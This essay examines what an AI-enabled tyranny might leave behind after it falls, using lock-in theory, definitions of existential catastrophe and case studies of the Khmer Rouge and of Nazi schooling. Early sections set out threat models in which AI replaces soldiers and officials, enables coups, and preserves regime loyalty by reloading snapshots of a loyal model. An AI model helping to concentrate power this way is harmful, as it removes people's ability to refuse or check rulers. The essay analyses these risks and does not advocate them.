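# What an AI-enabled tyranny could leave behind after it falls

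## What recovery from a fallen tyranny means

An AI-enabled tyranny is rule by one person or a small group, unchecked by the people they govern, that depends on artificial intelligence for force, surveillance, administration or persuasion. Older dictatorships depend on people for all of these. The dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, clerks who will keep the files and informers who will fill them, and any of these people may refuse, leak, desert or join a plot. The fear is that AI could do their work and leave nobody in a position to refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Projects that large have so far needed the cooperation of a great many people, but a small group with a big enough AI workforce would not need it.

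Parts of an AI-enabled tyranny already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as heavy reliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight, appear in democracies as well as autocracies. The systems need not be advanced or even accurate. No government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI. A group that controlled an automated army might need only a small part of it to take power. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past where they could keep other forces from intervening.

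If such a regime rules for decades or centuries and then ends, whether the world recovers depends partly on what one means by recovery. The word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### How tyrannies end

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign war, resistance at home and the loss of a leader, usually in some combination. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The Soviet Union loosened under Khrushchev after Stalin's death, and collapsed a few years after Gorbachev came to power. These examples include only regimes that fell, and North Korea's still stands. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument appears in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), holds that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. He argues that as long as freer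 countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn tends to weaken their faith in the system.

An autocratic regime usually survives its leader's natural death. *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases and still in power after five years in 76%. After coups, revolts, term limits and other exits, the figures were 43% and 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a revolt is often an attack on the regime itself, but the survival rate after a natural death is high even without it. The people around a dead dictator have privileges to protect, so they unite to keep the regime in power. This is consistent with Caplan's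 point, because a regime can outlive its leader and still change course, as the Communist Party did when it kept power after Stalin's death but gave up much of his terror.

AI could weaken each of these causes. A state whose AI was far ahead of its rivals' might gain so large a military lead that nobody could invade it, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours for its heirs to envy. At home, surveillance could find the organisers of a revolt early, and if the economy ran without human labour, strikes would not deprive the regime of anything it needed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) distinguishes revolts that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow from those that succeed against these supporters. If loyal machines replaced the army, no general could stage a coup or allow one, and a regime with a large enough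 advantage in power could defeat a revolt from below. Succession could also matter less, because AI systems do not age. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies.

None of this guarantees that the regime will last. A regime that falls short of world rule still has rivals, and they will have AI too. Inside the regime, whoever runs the essential systems gains power that a faction could use in a contested succession without an open coup, as *Pathways to Collapse* describes. The technology may also fail. Frightened people say and do misleading things, so surveillance systems train on evasive and censored signals, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* puts it. The regime then has to decide how readily the system should raise an alarm. If it flags too many people, innocent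 ones suffer and protest, but if it flags too few, real opponents escape notice and organise. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* gives China's zero-COVID controls as an example of flagging too many, because monitoring marked enormous numbers of people as potential risks. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that autonomous AI might itself act against the regime, which could not frighten it into confessing.

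The arguments about surveillance apply best to governments that still need their people's cooperation. A regime with an automated army and economy could tolerate many false alarms. But even Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who think AI could probably keep an institution's goals stable if its founders wanted that badly enough, concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift. A ruler might also give up power. The philosopher William MacAskill allows for this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he thinks someone who never has to hear an opposing argument is less likely to reflect seriously. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, a regime that lasts for many millennia or forever, at below 1%, though it admits that its calculation is highly simplified. If AI-enabled tyrannies do arise, many may fall.

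### What an end could restore

The end of a regime means only that its rulers, and its rules for choosing them, are gone. What replaces them may be no better. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and found that more than half of the breakdowns led straight to another autocracy. In Iran, for example, mass protest drove out the Shah in 1979, and clerics set up a new dictatorship. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that democracy follows less often where one person had wide personal discretion over policy, and less often where force or violence ended the regime. An AI-enabled tyranny might well have both features, since it would put great power in few hands and would be hard to remove without force.

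Even a good successor can restore some things and not others. Imagine a country whose average income is 100 when a tyrant takes over, and would have grown by 2% a year without him. Under his rule the economy shrinks and then regrows, so that when he falls thirty-five years later, income is back at 100. The country has recovered its earlier condition but not its baseline, the path it would have followed without the regime, on which income would now be about 200. Because the baseline keeps growing by 2% a year, the country must grow faster than that to catch up. The gap that remains after the regime ends is its legacy, and recovery, in the strict sense, means shrinking that gap towards zero.

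The range of futures still open to the country is a separate question. A country may grow quickly and close the gap in everything a statistician could measure, yet lose some possible futures in the meantime, for example because a language has died out or another power has settled territory (on Earth or around other stars) that was once free for anyone. A country in ruins, far below both its earlier condition and its baseline, may still have as many long-run possibilities as it ever had.

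None of these restorations brings back the dead. A population can return to its old size, or even to the size it would otherwise have reached, but with different people in it. Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, perhaps over 100 million according to 80,000 Hours. The victims' loss was complete when they died, and the later prosperity of some of the countries those regimes ruled does not reduce it. A full account of a fallen tyranny therefore has to count the deaths separately from any legacy that may or may not fade.

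The baseline may itself be bad. Without one dictator, a country might have had another, which would have been fairly likely in some countries because so many autocracies replace other autocracies. It might also have fought a different war or declined more slowly. A society that returned exactly to its baseline would have undone the regime's effects but might still be badly off, while never returning might leave it better off if the experience had taught people to build institutions they would not otherwise have built. A legacy is therefore a difference from the baseline, and it can be good or bad. Historians and economists can't observe the baseline, so they have to estimate it, usually from people or places that resembled the regime's victims but escaped the regime, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the resemblance is.

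### Path dependence, lock-in and washing out

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on an earlier event that could easily have gone another way. For example, a city's street plan is path-dependent if the city grew around a line that a surveyor chose arbitrarily.

Lock-in is the stronger idea, and its best-known definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course, so a lock-in can happen without anyone living through it noticing. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in in terms of what is almost impossible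 to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it raises the question of who should be able to make the change, which is hard to answer if the inhabitants are beings designed not to want it. They admit as a weakness that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from one that a society reached after long thought.

The definition does not require anything to stay the same, so it can apply to a tyranny that has fallen. MacAskill gives the example of either the United States or China becoming dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI. In either case the system of government might change beyond recognition, and the long-run future might still depend on which country had become dominant. So a tyranny could fall after a century and still have closed off most possible futures. MacAskill also points out that no sharp line divides lock-in from strong path dependence,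 since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree.

A regime could last forever even if it lacked the means to do so when it began. Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that has fallen did not reach it, but something it set up may have.

The usual objection is that the effects of wars, creeds and dynasties blur into everything that comes after them, and that over a long enough time only extinction has a predictable effect. On this view, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls persistence scepticism, even a global dictatorship would eventually cease to matter. History so far supports the sceptics, in that civilisation has always been in flux.

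MacAskill accepts the burden of proof: to escape the objection, an effect must be path-dependent, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. He replies that past change is poor evidence of future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Society has kept changing because rulers die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, inventions upset the established order, and outsiders interfere. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. Its makers could have it enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not strayed. Technology might reach a point where little was left to invent. A world government would have no outsiders, and where outsiders did exist, they would be kept out by defence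 dominance, a condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it.

He also thinks extinction is less special than the objection assumes. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no civilisation from Earth settled this part of the cosmos, he gives roughly even odds that aliens eventually would. Extinction would then mostly change who lived here. Someone who thinks that change matters is already judging the quality of distant futures, and so has less reason to refuse to judge futures under dictatorships.

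This seems right, but MacAskill is mainly defending the possibility that a regime or its values might endure, and a fallen regime is a harder case for him. Its fall is evidence that the future was not yet locked in. The war, revolt or succession dispute that overturned the rulers can presumably go on eroding what they left behind. But some legacies need no help from the regime once they exist, as when settlers hold a star system that nobody can take from them. Other legacies may be locked in soon after the fall, before they have faded. Suppose the regime's propaganda has shifted public opinion, and the shift halves every thirty years. If a successor government draws up an AI-enforced constitution thirty years after the fall, half of the shift remains to influence the drafting, and some of it could become permanent. MacAskill's own example of an early event that might affect the far future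 in this way is a happier one, the American founders' writing down of liberal values some 250 years ago.

### Catastrophe by outcome and by expectation

Writers on the long-term future use the term existential catastrophe for an event that destroys a large part of the value humanity's future could have had, whether or not humanity dies out. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the term that give different results for a tyranny. Its example is an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the whole world that seems highly likely to be permanent. If the term refers to what actually happens (an ex post definition), people judging the takeover shortly afterwards cannot be sure it was an existential catastrophe, though they would naturally call it one. There is some chance that the dictatorship will prove short-lived, in which case the takeover was never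 an existential catastrophe. If the term refers instead to a loss of expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, the takeover was an existential catastrophe from the day it happened, even if the dictatorship later falls.

Greaves describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Suppose the future is worth 100 without the regime and nothing if the regime lasts forever. The takeover then cuts the expected value from 100 to 1, which is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is a 50% loss or a 90% loss (Greaves considers either reasonable). If the regime does fall, the expected value returns to 100. Greaves describes this sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe, a term that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event as good as an existential catastrophe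 is bad.

The recovery may stop short of 100. If it stops at 95, the missing 5 is the regime's legacy, and judged by outcome the takeover was a terrible event but not an existential catastrophe. If it stops at 30, the takeover was an existential catastrophe by outcome as well, even though the regime is long gone.

Each definition has awkward cases. If we judge by outcome, helping a stranger across the road could count as an existential catastrophe, provided it led through a very unlikely chain of accidents to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this strange, though perhaps not fatal to the definition, and leans towards defining existential catastrophe by expected value. That definition suits someone deciding beforehand how hard to fight a takeover, but for a regime that has already ended, we want to know the outcome.

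Greaves also describes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than would be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that of extinction. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that one might add a condition of permanence to the definition to exclude it. Still, it clearly shows how a complete recovery can follow a loss that nothing makes up for.

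### Legacies that fade and legacies that last

The total harm from a tyranny's legacy depends on its size and on how long it lasts, and over long periods duration matters far more. The unit here is one year's worth of value, meaning everything good about one year on the baseline, and distant years count the same as near ones.

Suppose a tyranny leaves the world 10% worse off than it would have been, and this loss halves every 30 years. The total loss is the same as if the full 10% lasted for 30 / ln 2 years, or about 43, and then vanished, which comes to about 4.3 years' worth of value. Now suppose the tyranny leaves a loss of only 1%, too small for most people to notice, that never fades. Over a million years, this adds up to 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 years' worth of value. By comparison, a century in which the regime destroyed all value would lose 100 years' worth.

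So if every legacy fades at something like the first rate, nearly all of the harm comes from the reign itself. If even a slight legacy lasts, it does a hundred times as much harm as the reign. Even a 1% chance that the 1% loss is permanent gives an expected loss of 100 years' worth of value, the same as the century of total loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* applies similar reasoning to a choice in which governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction this century by forming a strong world government, but doing so would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. On a simple calculation, forming the government would lose about five times as much expected value as it saved.

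These results depend heavily on their assumptions. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the loss that never fades is worth about 1 year of value and the century of total loss about 63, so the century becomes the greater loss. Civilisation may also not last the million years. If it ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of ending each year from some other cause, it could expect to last about 10,000 years, and the lasting loss would be about as large as that of the terrible century. The calculation also treats every year as equally valuable, which understates the lasting loss if civilisation grows and overstates it if civilisation dwindles. Finally, it gives the worst possible year a value of zero, but life under a tyranny could be worse than nothing, and a century of it would then be a loss of more than 100 years of value.

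The weakest assumption is that the legacy never fades. Records trace legacies over a few thousand years at most, and a loss that halved every 70,000 years would look constant over that period. If it started at 10%, it would add up to the equivalent of losing everything for about 10,000 years. Historical evidence can show that a legacy has faded or has not faded yet, but claiming that it never will requires an argument about what could still reverse it.

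## Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge: mass killing

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until January 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion drove them out. About a fifth of the population died under their rule. The regime fell more than four decades ago, so researchers have had time to see which effects of the killing have lasted.

The Khmer Rouge wanted a nation of rice farmers. They emptied the cities, abolished money and private property, shut the secondary schools and put people to work in labour camps. *State Repression, Exit, and Voice* (Bühler and Madestam, 2023) describes party documents that set a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare, when Cambodian farmers had previously averaged about one. The officials in charge knew little about farming. When harvests fell short, the party purged the labourers and then the officials. It carried out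 these mass killings even though its whole economic plan depended on human labour, a reason to keep people alive that an AI-enabled tyranny would lack if machines grew its food.

### Who died

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so estimates of the death toll must be indirect. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, projected the 1962 population forward to 1975 and the 1998 population back to 1979. He allowed for births, migration and the deaths that would have happened without the regime, and counted the remaining gap between the two populations as excess deaths. Because the inputs were uncertain, he repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing values for 47 of them at random from plausible ranges. His median estimate is 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the people who lived under the regime, and 95% of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million.

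Earlier estimates of the death toll ran from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge produced the highest by adding up reported deaths without checking whether several relatives had reported the same one. Demographers working for the Khmer Rouge tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results*. All these figures exclude deaths from the civil war that brought the regime to power. For the 1970s as a whole, Heuveline, in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, estimated that about a third of the people alive in 1970 died but would have survived the decade in normal conditions.

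About 1.1 million people died violently, on Heuveline's median estimate. They were somewhat more than half of the dead, and over 80% of them were men or boys. Hunger, disease and overwork caused most of the other deaths. Life expectancy at birth fell to about 17 years for women and 8 for men.

The regime targeted particular groups. UConn Today's *Resisting The “Wheels of History”* lists teachers, lawyers, civil servants, doctors and artists, along with the Muslim Cham minority, ethnic Vietnamese, and Khmer whose families came from southern Vietnam. An earlier survey of refugees and households around the capital found that army officers, police, managers and clergy (in Cambodia, mostly Buddhist monks) faced very high risks, but it covered only people the researcher could reach.

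*The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (de Walque, 2004) uses a better sample, 15,557 women who told interviewers in 2000 what had happened to each of their siblings. Death rates were higher among people from urban families and among the brothers of women who had attended secondary school, whereas in most poor countries educated and urban people usually live longer. The survey missed families in which no sister survived, and for the age groups de Walque checked, it picks up only 28% to 65% of the deaths that Heuveline's method implies. If the regime wiped out educated families more often than others, the true gap between the groups was wider than the one he measured.

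Figures for single professions are more doubtful. *Three Essays on the Long-term Effects of Civil Conflicts in Cambodia* (Ouch, 2015) cites education ministry statistics that 75% of teachers died. The same statistics put deaths among school pupils at 67%, which cannot be reconciled with a national death toll of about a fifth of the population. A narrower count may be more reliable. Of 1,009 teachers in higher education before the regime, about 87 survived, and many surviving teachers left for Thailand.

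### The headcount and the people in it

By January 1979 the population had fallen from about 8.1 million to somewhere between 6.1 and 6.6 million. Then people married. First marriages peaked in 1979 both for women born in 1955–59 and for women born in 1960–64, de Walque found, though the two peaks would normally have come about five years apart. In the early 1980s, women in their twenties and early thirties had a better than 30% chance of giving birth in any one year. According to World Bank figures in IndexMundi's *Cambodia*, girls under five made up 17% of the female population in 1970, 12.7% in 1981 and 20.3% in 1987. (Part of that last rise reflects how few adults there were.)

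The 1998 census counted about 11.4 million people, which implies growth of roughly 3% a year since 1979. At that rate, the country regained its 1975 population in about eight years. In 2019 the National Institute of Statistics counted 15.55 million people, and Cambodianess' *Cambodia's population increases to 15.55 million* reports that this total excluded some 1.23 million migrants working abroad.

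Cambodia has nearly twice as many people as when the Khmer Rouge arrived, but it may still have fewer than it would have had without them. Heuveline estimates that the regime prevented about 360,000 births, in addition to the 1.9 million deaths. Together these made the population about 2.3 million, or 26%, smaller in 1979 than it would otherwise have been. If it had then grown at the same rate as it would have without the regime, it would still be 26% short, with 15.55 million people in 2019 instead of about 21 million. The baby boom probably closed some of this gap, but nobody knows how much, because that depends on how fast Cambodian families would have shrunk in peacetime.

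The damage shows more plainly in the age and sex structure of the population. Few babies were born between 1975 and 1979, and 22% of them died before age five, leaving a small generation that has been moving up through Cambodia's age structure ever since. Ouch found that in the 1998 census men were scarce among people born from 1950 onwards, and scarcest among those born in 1954–56. The ratio of men to women was close to normal only among people born after the regime. *Gender After Genocide* puts the share of working-age men who died at 50–70%, which looks too high. If about half of the country's 4 million males were of working age, Heuveline's median estimate of 1.27 million male deaths would equal only a little over 60% of them, even if all the dead had been of working age.

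Still, by 2000 no more than 5% of women born between 1950 and 1964 had never married. They married men closer to their own age and schooling, and more often men younger than themselves. But many were widowed or did not stay married. In 1998, 79% of women born between 1950 and 1965 had a living spouse, compared with 96% of men born in the same years.

### Schooling, earnings, trust and poverty

Children who were ten in 1975 missed most of their education, and few returned to complete it. Ouch compared people born between 1950 and 1965 by how many of their primary-school years fell in the decade of civil war and Khmer Rouge rule. Each disrupted year reduced men's completed schooling by three to four months and their later earnings by 6.6–8.6%. Women lost slightly less schooling, and Ouch detected no effect on their earnings. Islam, Ouch and colleagues later published a version of this analysis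 as *The long-term effects of civil conflicts on education, earnings, and fertility* (2016).

Ouch's study cannot separate the effects of the Khmer Rouge from those of the war before them, when many schools had already closed. For the self-employed, Ouch also had to divide household income equally among the adults who worked, which blurs any difference in earnings between a husband and his wife. Merrouche (2011), in *The long term educational cost of war*, instead used differences in landmine contamination between districts and, according to Ouch, found no effect on earnings. Even if Ouch is right, this legacy will have nearly ended by the 2060s, because nobody born after the schools reopened lost those years of schooling, and nearly all the people who did will have died by then.

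Poverty could last longer, since parents can pass it on to their children. The Khmer Rouge accidentally created a good test of this when they drew an internal border along National Road 4 in Kampong Speu province. Ta Mok, a Pol Pot loyalist who executed educated people and former officials, ruled one side. Chou Chet, known as Sy, ruled the other and let some of these people live and work in the cooperatives. Engineers had routed the road over the easiest ground in the 1950s, and the land is much alike on both sides, so it was nearly random which man ruled a village near the road.

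In 2011 the share of poor households was about 4 percentage points, or a fifth, higher on Mok's side than on Sy's. In 1998 literacy was 8 points lower on Mok's side, and children born there long after the regime weighed less for their age. A poverty trap would explain this. With nobody nearby to teach a trade and no income to spare, parents put their children to work on the farm, and those children later face the same choice. The Khmer Rouge destroyed the village records of the 1962 census, so nobody can confirm that the two sides started out equal. Both men's zones were repressive, so the gap reflects the difference between a brutal ruler and a somewhat less brutal one, and the total harm done by the regime was presumably larger.

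Bühler and Madestam used chance variation in rainfall to study the effects of the killing across Cambodia. Heavy rain late in the wet season floods the rice, and the Khmer Rouge sent extra labourers wherever the harvest was good. Communes (groups of villages) with unusually little late rain in 1975–77 therefore received more labourers, and more people died there. The average commune has 408 bodies in mass graves, and these communes have about 389 more. Four decades later, people in these communes were less trusting, by 12% of a standard deviation, and took less part in local associations. The opposition's share of their vote in 2013 was also 4.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 37.5%. Bühler and Madestam's explanation is that repression taught people both to want a check on their rulers and to keep quiet about it, and a secret ballot lets them do both. People born after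 1978 show the same pattern, though their loss of trust is smaller.

They checked this by repeating the analysis with rainfall from 64 other three-year periods, and the result for the actual period stood out clearly. The method still assumes that those dry seasons changed later politics only through repression, and it measures only the extra effect of living near the worst places. If the Khmer Rouge made every Cambodian less trusting, a comparison between communes would miss it. Ouch looked for that broader effect by having Cambodians play games for real stakes. People who had lived through the regime as children or young teenagers were less trusting and less generous than people born later, but they were also older, so it is hard to separate the effect of the regime from the effect of age.

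The two comparisons of places give different results. Bühler and Madestam found no link between repression and present-day assets or schooling, while the villages along National Road 4 differ in both, though not in trust. I think both results can be right, because the two designs cover different killings. The regime sent people from all over the country to die in the rice communes, and the survivors went home afterwards. In Kampong Speu, Mok's men killed people whom the villages would have needed later. The lack of a trust gap there means little, since nearly everyone on both sides said that neighbours knew and helped one another.

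The killing may also have harmed children by leaving a shortage of men. In *The Intergenerational Effect of Cambodia's Genocide on Children's Education and Health*, Islam, Ouch and colleagues report that children whose parents were of marrying age in the 1970s did worse at school and in health where the killing was heavier. The size of the effect is doubtful. In Ouch's earlier version, each extra percentage point of mortality lowers the share of children in the right school grade by 7.5 points. Only about 12% were in the right grade, so two extra points would have left none. The figure makes more sense as the difference between a district where nobody died and one where everybody did. On that reading, a typical difference between districts of 16 points of mortality lowers the share by just over one point.

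### If the killing were global

Vietnam helped Cambodia reopen its schools, and medical knowledge survived abroad despite what the Khmer Rouge did to Cambodia's doctors. A regime that did the same to the whole world would leave no undamaged country to help the survivors or to compare them with. German science after 1933 makes it easier to judge how much knowledge is lost with scholars. Whether the population would recover is a simpler question.

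Many writers on the long-term future assume that humanity would recover from a far larger loss of life. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it would probably recover even from a disaster that killed 99% of people. The arithmetic seems to support this. One per cent of today's population of about 8 billion is 80 million. If the survivors grew at 3% a year, as Cambodia's population did after 1979, they would number 8 billion again in about 150 years. At 0.5% a year it would take about 920 years, which is still short compared with how long civilisation could last.

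But the arithmetic depends on an assumption of population growth, which the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears question in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A population with modern medicine needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and most people already live in countries below that level. Geruso and Spears have counted more than two dozen countries where average lifetime births per woman fell below 1.9, and none has since returned to replacement level. At 1.6 births per woman, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, so the population of 80 million survivors would shrink to about 5 million in ten generations.

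Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in the same volume, show that in standard models of population growth, events smaller than extinction can also have lasting effects on population size. If couples have the same number of children however many people there are, a massacre that kills a fifth of humanity leaves every later generation a fifth smaller than it would have been. But if land or food limits the population, survivors have more land each, more of their children live, and the population grows back to its old limit. Europe after the Black Death fits the second kind of model reasonably well, though recovery took well over a century.

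Cambodia's baby boom looks like the same kind of rebound, but it is weak evidence for one. The rush of weddings in 1979 suggests that couples were catching up on postponed marriages. *The impact of armed conflict on adolescent transitions* mentions two other motives that researchers have proposed, the wish to rebuild families and the low cost of raising children. None of these explanations requires a ceiling. Above all, Cambodians already had large families. Even under the Khmer Rouge, when people were starving, the fertility rate was about 4.2 children per woman, roughly twice what most of the world has now. The boom shows how fast a high-fertility country regrows once the killing stops, but it is almost no guide to what would happen in low-fertility countries such as Italy or South Korea.

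The evidence from low-fertility countries doesn't fully apply either. All of them kept their cities, contraception, pensions and long schooling. A disaster that destroyed these might push families back towards the five or six children of farming societies. More of those children would die, as they did in Cambodia, but the population could grow even so. A population may therefore regrow more easily after a deep collapse than after a shallower one, provided enough people survive.

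Suppose an AI-enabled tyranny kills half of humanity while machines keep the cities running, and then falls. The survivors would still live in the conditions under which people now have too few children to replace themselves. Religious communities that keep having large families could eventually offset low birth rates elsewhere, if their children stayed in them. But a regime that wanted no rival loyalties might well have killed those communities first, much as the Khmer Rouge targeted the Cham.

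Even so, if the population failed to recover, the main cause would be low birth rates rather than the killing. In a population that shrinks by a quarter every 30-year generation, killing a fifth of the people brings the later decline forward by about 23 years, and killing 99% brings it forward by about 480. Whether the population ever grows again depends on how many children people have, so a tyranny would permanently reduce it mainly by changing that or by leaving too few people to carry on. I would not assume that populations always regrow, but Geruso and Spears's argument gives about as much reason to doubt regrowth in peaceful modern societies as among the survivors of a tyranny.

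### Different people

Cambodia's population was back to 8.1 million by about 1987, after 1.9 million deaths under the Khmer Rouge. Theories of population ethics differ sharply on whether new people can make up for the dead.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Suppose each of the 1.9 million victims had 40 good years ahead, a loss of 76 million years of life. If the survivors then had 1.9 million children they would not otherwise have had, and each lived 65 good years, the gain would be about 124 million years. The result is a net gain, which many people find monstrous. A defender of the total view can reply that the victims would have had children too. Compared with a Cambodia where the killing never happened, a quarter of the population is missing in each generation, so the loss grows without end unless births catch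 up. The total view therefore makes the killing look either better than it was or far worse, depending on the birth rate.

Person-affecting views judge an outcome by whom it is good or bad for. On the usual version, nobody misses out if a happy person is never created, so a new life cannot compensate for a lost one. The 76 million years of life stay lost however many babies are born afterwards. A drawback of this reasoning is that, if nobody is worse off for never having existed, a world that dwindles to 5 million contented people has lost nothing by being small. Irrecoverable depopulation then matters only for its effects on people alive at the time. Someone who thinks both that the dead are irreplaceable and that an empty future would be a tragedy needs a theory that gives weight to each, and it is hard to say how much weight each should get.

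The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that who comes into existence depends on very small things, since a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. The Khmer Rouge changed whom Cambodians married and when, so hardly anyone born there in the 1980s would have existed without the regime. A boy in a district with many mass graves may be short for his age and behind at school, but he would almost certainly not exist if the regime had never ruled. Provided his life is worth living, it is hard to say that the regime made him worse off. For this reason, Parfit looked for a principle that compares outcomes without needing the same people in both, but he never found one that satisfied him. The estimates of what the killing did to the next generation already make this kind of comparison between groups of children, and the gap between the groups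 is real even though no child fell from one level to the other.

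## Germany after two dictatorships: changed beliefs

A tyranny also affects the people who survive it, especially those it teaches as children. Germany is a good place to study how long the effects of such teaching last. The Nazis ruled the whole country from 1933 to 1945, and a communist government ruled the east from 1949 until reunification in 1990. Researchers have since surveyed the beliefs of Germans who grew up under each regime and of Germans who did not.

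Beliefs can recover in two ways. People may change their minds within a few years once the regime stops teaching them the old beliefs. Otherwise recovery depends on generational replacement, as the people who hold those beliefs die and younger people take their place. That takes a lifetime and works only if children do not learn the old beliefs from their parents.

### Nazi schooling

Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) describes a maths lesson in which pupils had to work out what percentage of Germany's population were "aliens", meaning Jews (the answer was less than 1%). Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth's longer paper, *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), examines what remained of this teaching half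 a century later.

Voigtländer and Voth used the 1996 and 2006 waves of a national survey and kept the roughly 5,300 people whose parents and grandparents were German. These people lived in 264 towns and cities. The survey had seven questions about Jews, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth counted someone as a committed anti-Semite only if the person chose 6 or 7 on all three questions that concerned Jews alone: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 4% of Germans met this standard.

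About 10% of people born in the 1930s held very extreme anti-Jewish opinions, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950. After allowing for differences in sex, education and so on, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than the 3.6% found among everyone else. Average opinions differed much less. On all seven questions together, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than the rest, who averaged 3.15. Nazi teaching seems to have left many Germans with slightly worse opinions of Jews and a small minority with very extreme ones.

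These people still held anti-Semitic beliefs when they answered the survey, more than fifty years after Nazi teaching ended. The survey can't show how common those beliefs were in 1945. Perhaps 10% of these children became committed anti-Semites and stayed so, or perhaps 40% did and most later changed their minds.

Old age does not explain the result, because people born in the 1920s were even older and extreme views were less than half as common among them. This is odd, though, since they had spent more years under Nazi teaching than people born in the 1930s.

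The oddity concerns only men. Women born in the 1920s were more likely than other women to be committed anti-Semites, and both sexes scored higher than average on the seven questions together. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had died in the war. Many of them had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the fighting arm of the Nazi party's SS, which suffered very heavy casualties. In places with more anti-Semitic activity in the 1920s and 1930s, such as attacks on synagogues or letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded the beliefs of the men who died. If the explanation is right, the survey understates how many boys the regime won over, because many of them died before they could be surveyed.

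The effect on the youngest children is harder to explain. A child born in 1939 was six when the regime fell and had hardly started school. Voigtländer and Voth point to psychological studies in which preschool children already favour their own group, and to the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth and remembered daily nationalist instruction at the age of five or six. This evidence makes an early effect believable. But these children also lived through bombing, flight and defeat, which may have caused some of their bitterness.

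Differences between towns help to separate these explanations. In the 1890s and 1900s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme won more than 40% of the vote in some German districts. Where they had done well, people born in the 1930s became much more anti-Semitic than their neighbours of other ages. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 points in a town where these parties had won no votes, and by about 12 points in one where they had averaged 20%. It is hard to see why bombing or defeat would have had three times the effect in towns that had voted for anti-Semites before 1914, but propaganda that confirmed what parents and neighbours already thought could easily have done so.

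The effect did not depend on how many radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members a town had. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations were mainly responsible for it. They infer this by elimination, because every German child went to a Nazi school and there is no town without Nazi schooling to compare with. Their conclusion fits what Heck wrote about his own generation, that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition.

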